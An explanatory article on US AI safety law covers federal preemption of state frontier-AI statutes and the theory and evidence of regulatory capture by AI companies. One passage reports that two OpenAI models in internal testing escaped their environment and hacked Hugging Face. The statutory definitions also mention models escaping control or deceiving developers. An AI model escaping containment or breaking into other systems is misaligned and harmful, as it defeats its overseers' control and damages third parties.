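# Political risks of AI safety regulation and the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws

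## Who makes AI rules in the United States, and what preemption means

AI safety regulation is the body of laws and official practices meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make such rules, and since 2025 politicians, companies and campaigners have fought over whether federal law should override state law. This override is called preemption, and it is possible because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Supporters of preemption mostly want to end the "patchwork" of differing state AI laws that a company selling nationwide must obey at once. Opponents mostly fear losing the state laws and getting nothing equally strong in their place.

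### Federal and state rules

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Most of the federal law that binds AI companies is older and was written for particular sectors or particular wrongs. The Food and Drug Administration reviews diagnostic software that uses AI much as it reviews other medical devices. A lender that scores applicants with an algorithm must still obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about its chatbot. Congress has also passed laws on single problems, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the subject's consent. None of these laws requires the developer of a very capable general-purpose model to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to report what it finds.

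State legislatures have been busier. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one AI-related state law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, and reports that 31 states had set up committees to study the subject. Most of these laws concern uses of AI. Utah requires many chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, and a 2024 Colorado act puts a duty of care on those who build or use AI for important decisions about people (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and another that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a summary of that session by the law firm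 WilmerHale, also covers data brokers, advertising and AI auditing. So a federal law that preempted "state AI laws" would affect far more than the few statutes about catastrophic risk.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The safety side of the dispute centres on two of those few statutes. One is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Between the veto and the new bill, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the group's report, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design and disclose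 their own precautions and outsiders would get the means to check them.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The rewrite brought the act close to California's. It dropped, for example, a test based on spending more than $100 million on computing (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

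AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California act, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, now have almost identically worded definitions. Both use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a law applies to a model. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need just under four months. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

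Most of the duties fall on the large developers. Each must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it uses in response to the results, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), when it brings in outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

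Both acts define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Neither act covers job losses, discrimination or ordinary fraud.

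The acts differ mainly in speed, penalties and supervision.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
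| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In both states the attorney general sues for these penalties, and only large developers face them. The sums are small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of any large developer's yearly revenue. New York's office has somewhat wider powers than California's. It can add reporting and publication duties by rule, and it charges large developers for the cost of supervision. Those developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, which would require government permission to release a model, because the act gives the state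 no power to reject a proper filing.

Neither state specifies how safe a model has to be. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so a company with a vague framework has fewer commitments it can violate. The acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects employees who report dangers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise, that early rules could entrench bad policy, and that disclosures give later legislators information to use. They also write that California will need to go further.

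In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although SB 53 did not require it to, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why disclosure was not required. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody will usually fall outside all three categories. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. New York's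 act has the same definition, although the office there could add reporting duties by rule.

In November 2026 Newsom's administration proposed going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout development, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not yet binding. Illinois has already joined California and New York in passing a law. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which resembles the other two states' acts and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's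 *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). A developer that operates nationwide therefore has to track three frontier statutes that are very similar in substance but have different regulators and at least two different reporting deadlines.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow them even when state law conflicts. Congress can legislate only under a power the Constitution gives it. For AI that would ordinarily be its power over commerce between the states, and few lawyers doubt that this covers models that companies sell across the country. Courts recognise three ways a valid federal law can override state law.

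Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. For example, a federal AI act might bar states from enforcing any law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 would then be preempted, even if it were consistent with the federal rules. The California legislature used the same drafting technique in SB 53 itself. A clause near the end voids any city or county law on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk adopted on or after January 1, 2025. The Supremacy Clause plays no part there, because a state is overriding its own localities. The wording of such a clause determines which laws it displaces. A city ordinance on chatbots in schools would remain in force under SB 53 because it does not concern frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

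Courts infer field preemption, even without such a clause, when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Nuclear safety is the standard example. If Congress created an agency to license frontier models, with detailed rules for training, testing and release, a developer could argue that federal law now covered the whole field of frontier safety and preempted New York's act, even if the two sets of rules never conflicted.

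Conflict preemption displaces a state law only where it conflicts with federal law. Suppose a federal statute required developers to keep serious cyber incidents secret for 30 days while federal agents investigated. A company could not obey it and also report the same incident to New York within 72 hours, so the New York deadline would not apply to those incidents, but the rest of the act would stand. Courts also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state law obstructs Congress's goals, and this kind of conflict is harder to predict. Both state acts include provisions to avoid some conflicts. Developers may redact published documents to comply with federal law, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

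All three kinds of preemption require a federal law. A president's policy preference is not a law, and an executive order is chiefly an instruction to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though the president was trying to carry out an international court's judgment. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but the Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that they may do so only within the authority Congress has given them. An agency that wanted to override SB 53 would thus need a statute that lets it regulate the same conduct. Because there is no general AI statute, it would have to find that authority in a law written for another purpose.

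President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 did not cancel any state law. It told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes, in a comparison of national systems, that preempting these state acts generally takes an act of Congress, despite the order. The executive can still argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution, which requires a judge to agree, or use federal money to press a state to drop its law, which leaves the decision to the state.

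### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

How strict the rules are after preemption depends partly on whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor, such as the federal minimum wage, is a minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling bars states from going further. For many medical devices, for example, states may not impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

If Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days, the effect on state deadlines would depend on whether the federal rule was a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, while California's 15-day deadline would stop mattering in practice because developers would have to report to the federal government sooner. Under a ceiling, seven days would be the only deadline nationwide. Companies would have just one deadline to track, but warnings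 could come four days later than New York's rule allows.

A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule in place of those laws. In the seven-day example, a moratorium with no federal rule would leave developers with no deadline. Whether a federal rule would replace state laws became a central issue with the ten-year moratorium that Congress rejected in 2025. A pause on state laws may sound the same as "one national standard," but a pause without a federal standard removes developers' duties under state law and doesn't replace them.

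The difference may also matter in court. Congress can regulate private parties and displace state law in doing so, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because it commanded states and did not regulate private actors. A federal safety standard for AI developers would pass that test easily. A bare moratorium looks more vulnerable to challenge. Its defenders would reply that it gives developers a federal right to operate free of state rules, and the Court in *Murphy* explained the preemption clause in airline deregulation in roughly those terms. No court has settled the point for AI.

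States can also choose to defer to federal standards. Both acts let the state regulator recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in and meets the federal standard also satisfies the state rule, though New York still requires a copy of each report. If the federal standard later weakens, the regulator must withdraw the recognition. For incident reports, at least, this would give companies most of the convenience of a single rule without preemption, but only if there is a federal standard that qualifies.

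### Three political risks

A law that gives officials power over AI carries political risks even if its safety aims are sound. One is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve a particular group, usually the regulated industry, instead of the public. Officials can also use regulatory power as leverage, rewarding friends or punishing critics through their control over a company's permits, contracts or investigations. And a policy, or an attempt to block one, can provoke a backlash, meaning organised political opposition that may undo it.

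The preemption dispute raises all three because it decides which level of government holds the power and who can check it. Under a federal ceiling, an industry trying to capture regulation has to win only once, in Washington, and no state can then pass stronger rules to correct the result. Pritzker made a similar charge when he signed the Illinois act, blaming federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Companies also lobby state legislatures. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

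If federal officials enforced a ceiling on AI rules, state attorneys general would no longer be independent enforcers. A company the administration favoured could then escape scrutiny everywhere, and one it disfavoured could not cite another regulator's good opinion. Leaving the states in charge spreads that power among more people, including some governors and attorneys general with ambitions of their own. Either approach can provoke a backlash. Strict state laws can bring companies and their allies into politics to seek federal preemption, and preemption that cancels popular state laws without replacing them can turn voters, governors and legislators of both parties against its proponents.

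## How companies gain influence over the rules that bind them

Companies that want to shape AI law have an advantage, even without bribery or secrecy, because there are few of them and each has a great deal at stake. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on that advantage in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A ProMarket volume marking the article's fiftieth anniversary (2022) traces it to a study of electric utilities by Stigler and Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers, so Stigler wanted to know who, if not consumers, benefited from it.

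### Why small groups win

George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can subsidise a business, keep out its competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and they can trade these favours for them. Stigler allowed for exceptions in which regulation is "thrust upon" an industry, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the two are now closely associated.

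A hypothetical example shows why a few companies tend to win against the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $60 million a year each and would be worth $3 a year to each of 200 million people. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $600 million a year and the companies would lose $300 million. But each company could sensibly spend several million dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $3. The five companies can also agree on who pays the lobbyists, which 200 million people cannot do, and each of those people does best by leaving the work to somebody else.

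The economist Mancur Olson had set out this logic of organisation in 1965. Dickinson, a law professor, applies Olson's and Stigler's ideas to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislators should rarely write special laws for new technology and should rely on general law, such as tort, contract and fraud.

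Stigler probably put the case too strongly. A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. If industries simply got the regulation they wanted, it would be hard to explain the laws they fight and lose. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 53, which still became law. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered a more flexible version of the theory in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976).

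In Peltzman's model a regulator sets the price p that an industry may charge, and picks the price that brings the most political support. Support, M(p, π(p)), depends on the price itself, because consumers dislike high prices, and on the industry's profit π(p), because producers reward a regulator who lets them earn more. It reaches its maximum where

M_p + M_π·π'(p) = 0

Here M_p is the negative change in consumers' support when the price rises slightly, M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and π'(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. The regulator therefore raises the price until the next cent would lose as much support among consumers as it gains among producers.

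This price normally lies between the competitive and the monopoly price. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so a small cut barely reduces it but still pleases consumers, and the regulator gains by going lower. At the competitive price, producers earn no surplus and value a small increase highly. Peltzman assumes that consumers react mildly to the first small increase and more sharply to later ones, so the regulator gains by going higher. Without that assumption, angry enough consumers could keep the price at the competitive level.

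For example, suppose a product costs $2 to make and buyers take 10 − p units at price p. Profit is then (p − 2)(10 − p). Competition would push the price down to $2, and a monopolist would charge $6. Suppose also that the regulator's political support equals profit minus b(p − 2)², where b measures how severely consumers punish the regulator for high prices. To maximize support, the regulator chooses $4 if b is 1, $3 if b is 3, and $6 if b is 0, when consumers do not care about the price at all.

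No regulator sets the price of AI models, but the laxity of a safety rule can replace price in the model of regulation. Companies gain from a laxer rule, and the public objects more as the rule gets weaker. The model predicts laws that companies dislike but that lack the provisions they disliked most. SB 53 roughly fits, since legislators dropped liability provisions from it after lobbying. The model also predicts stricter rules when an accident draws public attention, and Newsom's administration proposed mandatory standards four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Neither case proves the model right. Legislators might have dropped the liability provisions because they thought them bad policy, and the break-in gave the governor a policy reason to act as well as a political opportunity.

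### Influence through information and shared outlook

Stigler and Peltzman both describe a trade of favours for support. Companies can also gain influence over officials who want nothing from them. In "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described how this can happen through the ordinary procedure for making federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them. A court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. The procedure sets no general limit on how much anyone may submit, so a company with many engineers and lawyers can send in large amounts of technical material, all of which the agency's staff must work through. Groups with small budgets cannot keep up and may drop out. If they do, the agency negotiates the details with the only party still able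 to follow them.

A company can get a similar advantage by withholding information. An agency that must ask a developer how its model works, what a test costs and which safeguards are feasible depends on the developer's answers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that private regulators oversee AI companies under government supervision, lists this dependence among the subtle routes to regulatory capture, along with professional networks that include both regulators and industry staff.

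Those networks can give regulators and companies the same outlook. People qualified to regulate AI are often also qualified to build it. Regulators may have studied with the same teachers and worked at the same companies as the developers they oversee, and they may expect to work at those companies again. According to *Both eyes open* (2023), a related paper on private AI regulators, this can lead to group-think about the risks. Even an honest official who learned at a laboratory to judge safety by benchmark scores may accept a company's scores as proof of safety, without any lobbying.

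All this makes capture easy to suspect but hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss asked anyone alleging capture to do three things: state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Showing that a rule suits a company is not enough, because good rules sometimes suit companies too.

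Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. It is weak if companies have made regulation less useful but the public still benefits from it. If lobbying removed valuable liability provisions from SB 53 but left disclosure duties that still help, the act would be a case of weak capture at most. A legislature should respond to weak capture by repairing the rule, since only strong capture supports abolishing it or starting again.

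### The experts' account

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to find out how these mechanisms work in US AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with European experts. Nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time took part. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most at the time. The six most common answers follow.

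| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research through funding, jobs and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their systems, or release only flattering ones |
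| Status | 7 | Draw on the prestige of engineers and chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor content, co-host events and cultivate journalists |

Fewer experts named older, cruder methods. Four said donations and gifts were important at the time, and one more expected them to become important. Only one mentioned flooding officials with paper, as Wagner described, and only one mentioned deliberate delay.

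Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak AI rules, or none. This differs from the usual reading of Stigler, in which established firms want strict rules that keep others out. Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation to affect competition. The finding also weakens Dickinson's argument, because declining to legislate is hardly a safe way to avoid capture if companies are working to prevent a law.

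Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that companies had already captured US policy, and report that most interviewees did not think so. The interviews record which channels of influence knowledgeable people considered important, but do not measure whether any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before any state had a frontier safety law, so there was no enforcement of one for companies to influence.

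### Setting the terms of the debate

Agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often, works before anyone drafts a law. A company that persuades legislators to see AI mainly as a race with China makes many safety rules look dangerous without arguing against any of them. It can also present its own voluntary policy as the natural template for regulation, or shift discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared arguing with them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

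In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it serve the country's values and interests. Senators were sometimes more confident than the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer but could not do so yet. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying it was not going to happen, though two of the scientists who testified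 had signed a public letter asking for one.

The hearings show that senators and companies shared these beliefs, but not where the senators got them. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the pause letter. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her figures do not clearly support this. She counts ten industry representatives, but gives the total as 16 participants in one place and 21 people who testified in another, and ten is slightly less than half of 21. Tracing the beliefs to industry would require a comparison with what the same senators believed before they met the companies, or with hearings that had other witnesses.

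News coverage gives a wider but less precise view. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles came from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common types were attempts to control the narrative, typically by saying that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

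That total reflects what journalists reported around four events, all outside the United States. It also includes cases that Carpenter and Moss would not consider capture. For example, a company can break copyright law without having captured the Copyright Office. A company that says regulation slows innovation may also be right about a particular rule, so we can't distinguish manipulation from fair argument using the count alone.

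### Safety work as an argument against rules

Safety research can become part of a company's case against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines six techniques that companies present as protective. Three of them can help a company avoid existing law: encryption, training that leaves data spread across many devices, and synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace or supplement real data. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data so that Google could see whether online ads led to purchases in shops. Google said the encryption kept it and its partners from seeing users' personally identifiable information. Many privacy laws apply only to that kind of information.

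The other three techniques, which are the open release of models, tests of what models can do, and methods for training models to behave well, can influence laws that do not exist yet. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing the software's importance to innovation, and the final act contains a partial exemption.

Yew and Judge describe a circular argument about testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety commitments, then call the science of testing too immature to support binding law. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, Anthropic wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies propose more research, which they help to fund. That research makes the voluntary commitments look more scientific and delays legislation.

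Yew and Judge relied on company statements and legal analysis rather than a statistical sample, so they show that safety work can serve this purpose but not how often it does. They also say that the techniques may protect people as the companies promise. A company can consistently argue that a test is good enough to tell it when to add safeguards but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. That argument becomes suspicious if the company keeps saying indefinitely that the test isn't ready, or if it asks for better evidence while withholding the data that would supply it.

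SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly fit this criticism. Companies write their own frameworks under these laws, which is close to the self-governance that worries Yew and Judge, but the frameworks are enforceable, and the required disclosures could end the argument from immaturity. It is also unclear who put the frameworks into the law, since Newsom's academic advisers had recommended a similar approach.

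The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points to a difference between what the industry supports in principle and in practice in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. In August 2024, the federal AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which AI Now interprets as a sign that industry expertise was leading the government. At about the same time, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, although it applied only to a narrow class of advanced models. The contrast shows that a company's support for "AI safety" is a poor guide to which binding rules it would accept. It does not prove bad faith, because companies had reasons to object to a liability bill while accepting voluntary tests.

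### What companies tell federal agencies

Public comments would be a good place to look for information capture of Wagner's kind in AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples of the results by hand.

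Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations did in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Companies may therefore leave the formal legal argument to their associations and contribute their own experience and reputation.

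The researchers had also expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters did, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Thirty-eight organisations, 5 percent of all commenters, produced 55 percent of the self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses. The researchers conclude that public comments alone provide little evidence of information capture by industry.

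The conclusion is sound for citations but weaker for Wagner's theory. Wagner worried about volume, but the study compared comments of equal length and left out appended reports, which are an obvious way to add volume. It also did not examine whether agencies changed anything in response, partly because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. Research on other subjects suggests that agencies can cite a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups to reject their arguments on the record, where a court could see that the agency had considered them.

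### Lobbyists and jobs

Companies can also reach officials outside the public docket. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of those active in 2023. One expert told them that members of Congress feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Some companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

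In reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each company reported about $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million that year, but a company's total covers every subject it lobbies on, from taxes to children's safety, and the reports do not break down spending by subject. They also leave out state lobbying, most advertising, research grants and election spending, which now involves far larger sums.

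These figures are small next to the companies' revenues, and they don't show which policies the companies lobbied for or against. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes lobbied on opposite sides. The figures are more useful for showing who can afford to attend every meeting, including the early ones. An expert on European policy told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone has drafted a proposal may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like.

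Moving between government and industry can bring the same access. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, Cédric O, a former minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in the United States in early 2024. Several expected them to become more common once rules existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them.

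Companies can also pay for people who stay in government. Congress has few technical staff, and outside money pays for some of them. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico report that Google and Microsoft helped fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Those fellows may well have improved the laws they worked on. A former staffer said that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, which could benefit the public, the funders, or both.

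### Are safety funders an interest group too?

Critics of AI safety policy say that its supporters have done the same thing. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. The critics argue that the fellows steered legislators towards distant dangers and licensing, and away from present harms such as discrimination. Research on industry influence has some similar backing, since RAND, the research organisation where the Wei study's lead author was a fellow, has also taken large grants from Open Philanthropy.

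*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines capture broadly enough that advocacy groups could be accused of it. Under its definition, regulators can advance the interests of the industry or "of other special interest groups". The paper lists many organisations trying to influence AI policy, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, as well as AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which have very different priorities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups AI might displace, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other professions, might try to use an AI regulator to protect their incomes.

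Defenders of the safety funders reply that a philanthropy does not sell the product or profit from a weaker rule. Horizon says that it has no policy agenda of its own and that the offices hosting its fellows direct their work. The fellows also fill a gap, since a Congress without technical staff would depend even more on company lobbyists. Wei and colleagues, like Carpenter and Moss, define capture as the work of industry, which would exclude philanthropies.

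The last argument only settles a question of terminology. A group with sincere beliefs and no financial stake can still move policy away from the public interest, and it may press harder because it is sincere. The safety funders are not entirely free of financial interests either, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But a charge against them needs the same proof as a charge against companies, including evidence that a policy shifted. Congress has passed no frontier safety law or licensing system, so the funders' influence there has had limited results so far. The critics have a stronger case that the funders have shifted lawmakers' attention, because the two state frontier acts cover catastrophic risk but not discrimination or job losses. Other state laws deal with discrimination, though, and a legislature may reasonably take up one problem at a time.

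### Telling capture from persuasion

A regulator that never listened to AI companies would write bad rules, because developers know what a test costs, how long an investigation takes and which safeguards fail in practice. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Meetings, donations and ties to former colleagues are therefore reasons to examine a decision more closely, but they do not show that it was wrong.

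An inquiry into regulatory capture can start with the claim that changed the official's mind. Suppose a company tells a state that it cannot report a serious incident in less than 15 days, and the state extends its deadline. If engineers with no stake in the outcome agree, the company has supplied useful expertise. If the company's own records show that it routinely identifies such incidents within two days, and the regulator never asked for those records, capture is a serious possibility. Successive drafts of the rule, meeting logs and internal messages would show when the deadline changed and who asked for the change. It would also help to know whether the company told other audiences something different, and whether critics had the time and data to respond.

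Even good records would not settle what the public interest required, which is part of the test. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. Two people who agree on every fact about the lobbying could therefore disagree about the removal of liability provisions from SB 53. Someone who cares most about innovation could regard it as an improvement, while someone who cares most about compensation for victims could call it capture.

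Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's own interests. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies that warn about capture are sincere, and they cite a study which found that claims of capture helped justify deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. A company that claims a safety law is the result of capture should have to meet the same standard of proof as a campaigner who makes that claim about a weak law.

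Comparing states with different reporting deadlines can supply some of the missing evidence, and a single national deadline would rule out that comparison. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports will be a test from January 2027. If developers meet it without trouble, California will have grounds to doubt anyone who says that 15 days is the shortest workable deadline. If the early reports are wrong or useless, the companies' case for more time will be stronger.

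## When safety rules protect large companies from competitors

A safety rule can weaken competition even if no company lobbied for it and every duty in it is sensible. Much of the work of complying, such as writing a safety framework, testing the model, keeping records and answering the regulator's questions, costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench the leading companies because only large laboratories can afford them.

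### A fixed cost and a revenue threshold

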